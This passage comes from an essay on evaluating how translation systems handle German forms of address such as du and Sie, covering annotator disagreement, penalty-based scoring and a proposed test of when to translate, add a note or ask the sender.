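Those readers won't all react the same way. The usual remedy is to ask three people and keep the majority's answer, which treats whoever disagrees as mistaken. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises the case against this. Disagreement often persists as researchers collect more ratings, and on matters such as offence it depends partly on who the raters are.

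Some disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which arises when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Jeong and colleagues found 696 disagreements in their first round of 1,908 annotations and traced them mainly to vague definitions, a source of noise, so they clarified the guidelines and ran a second round. If native speakers still disagree after the instructions are clear, their disagreement reflects the language itself.

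Suppose ten German speakers read an email between colleagues who have never met, and six would write *du* while four would write *Sie*. A majority label counts *Sie* as an error, although four of the ten would use it. If researchers keep all ten labels, they can compare the split with a model's predicted probabilities, for example by adding up the absolute differences. A model that is certain of *du* is off by 0.4 for each form, or 0.8 in total. A model that predicts an even split is off by 0.2 in total.

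When six annotators choose *du* and four choose *Sie*, it also matters who they are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators by how much they agreed with one another, using 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Modelling these groups gave better results than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately. If the six came from Vienna and the four from Leipzig, each city would have a clear norm, and the system would need to know where the recipient lives rather than assume that both forms suit everyone.

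Even if 60% of readers would write *du*, the system still has to choose one form for the email. Someone who would write *du* may not mind receiving *Sie*. If none of the ten readers objects to *Sie* and two object to *du*, then *Sie* is the safer choice, even though most of them would have written *du*. Tests of politeness should therefore record which forms people would accept as well as which one they prefer.

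### A test of the whole decision

All of these methods score a text. None of them scores the decision to translate without comment, add a note or ask the user. The richest brief in Haznitrama and Oh's study allowed systems to put clarifications in brackets, but the study has no separate score for whether a clarification was worth the reader's time. Jeong and colleagues did score clarifying questions, but separately from speech levels. Their annotators agreed only weakly about them, with a kappa of 0.33. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

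Tests from outside translation can supply part of the evaluation. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations with deliberate flaws to test LLM judges. The flaws include silently picking one reading of an ambiguous question and hedging on a question the assistant could have answered. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests when a system should ask for clarification. It keeps only questions where the ambiguity is noticeable, no reading is overwhelmingly likely, and the answer depends on the reading. A test of politeness should also include cases with one overwhelmingly likely reading, to check whether the system avoids asking unnecessary questions.

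The test could work like this:

1. Volunteers contribute messages they have really sent, and say who each one was for.
2. The researchers write several versions of each message. Some settle the relationship and others leave it open.
3. The system translates the message, translates it with a note, or asks a question, which the sender answers.
4. Speakers of the target language imagine that they are the recipient. They read the translation and say whether the form of address is fine, odd or offensive.
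5. The senders rate the experience separately.

Jeong and colleagues' annotators found it hard to agree on whether a question was needed. The researchers can work this out afterwards by comparing how much each action burdened the people involved, so nobody has to decide in advance.

#### One message, three versions

For example, a system might have to translate three versions of a message into German. All three say "Thanks for yesterday. Can you send me the photos?", but one begins "Hi Grandad", another begins "Dear Ms Keller", and the third has no greeting.

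Suppose half of the people who send the version without a greeting are writing to a photographer they hired, and the other half are writing to someone they met on a group hike. Twenty readers play each recipient. Each reader who finds the form odd adds 5 penalty points, and each reader who is offended adds 20.

When 20 readers take the photographer's role, 12 see nothing wrong with *du*, 6 find it odd and 2 are offended. With a penalty of 5 for odd and 20 for offended, *du* averages (6 × 5 + 2 × 20) ÷ 20, or 3.5. None of them mind *Sie*. When they take the hiker's role, none mind *du*, but 13 find *Sie* odd and 2 are offended because they think the sender is being cold, so *Sie* averages 5.25. Since either recipient is equally likely, the average penalty overall is 1.75 for *du* and about 2.6 for *Sie*.

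For the versions with a greeting, suppose the penalty is 14 points for using *Sie* to the grandfather and 11 for using *du* to Ms Keller. As in the earlier calculation, the penalty is 2 points for asking the sender a question and 0.5 for adding a note, which leads the sender to correct 70% of wrong forms. For simplicity, suppose also that asking always leads to the right form.

| What the system does | "Hi Grandad" | "Dear Ms Keller" | No greeting | Total |
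|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes *du* | 0 | 11 | 1.75 | 12.75 |
| Always writes *Sie* | 14 | 0 | 2.6 | 16.6 |
| Always asks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Follows the greeting, otherwise writes *du* | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Follows the greeting, otherwise writes *du* with a note | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The system that always asks how well the user knows the recipient never offends anybody, so a benchmark that scored only the translations would rank it first. Here it does worse than both systems that read the greeting, because asking that question of someone who has written "Hi Grandad" wastes their time and should count as a mistake.

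In the version without a greeting, the relationship is completely unknown, but asking still loses more points than silently choosing *du*, because most photographers don't mind the familiar form. With these figures, asking is better than adding a note only when a silent guess would lose more than 5 points on average. A message that might be going to a father-in-law could easily pass that threshold, and a system that didn't ask would then lose points for a missed question.

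#### Two sets of ratings

*AskQE* (2025) offers one way for a sender who can't read German to check the translation. A system translates the German back into the sender's language, answers questions about the original and the back-translation, and warns the sender if the answers differ. This would catch a wrong date, but it would miss the difference between the informal *Kannst du* and the formal *Können Sie*, because both come back as "Can you".

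The test has to tell senders in English what the system did, for example "written as to a friend", so they can say whether they wanted that and whether any question or note from the system was worth reading. Evaluators should not average these ratings with the recipients'. A sender may be delighted that a message sounds friendly while the recipient finds it presumptuous, and an average would make that translation look acceptable. If the sender knew that the informal *du* might seem presumptuous and chose it anyway, the system did its job, even if the recipient disliked the result.

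Translation into English needs a different measure, because an English "you" can't offend anyone by being too familiar, but the recipient can still misread the sender. To test for this, Korean volunteers could write to a business partner and privately report how annoyed they were. British readers would see the English translation, with or without a note explaining the Korean formality, and guess how annoyed the writer was. A note is worth including if it brings their guesses closer to what the writer reported. Some of the writers should be content and use formal endings only because they like them. If a note makes readers suspect a quarrel with one of these writers, the system should lose more points than it would for adding no note.
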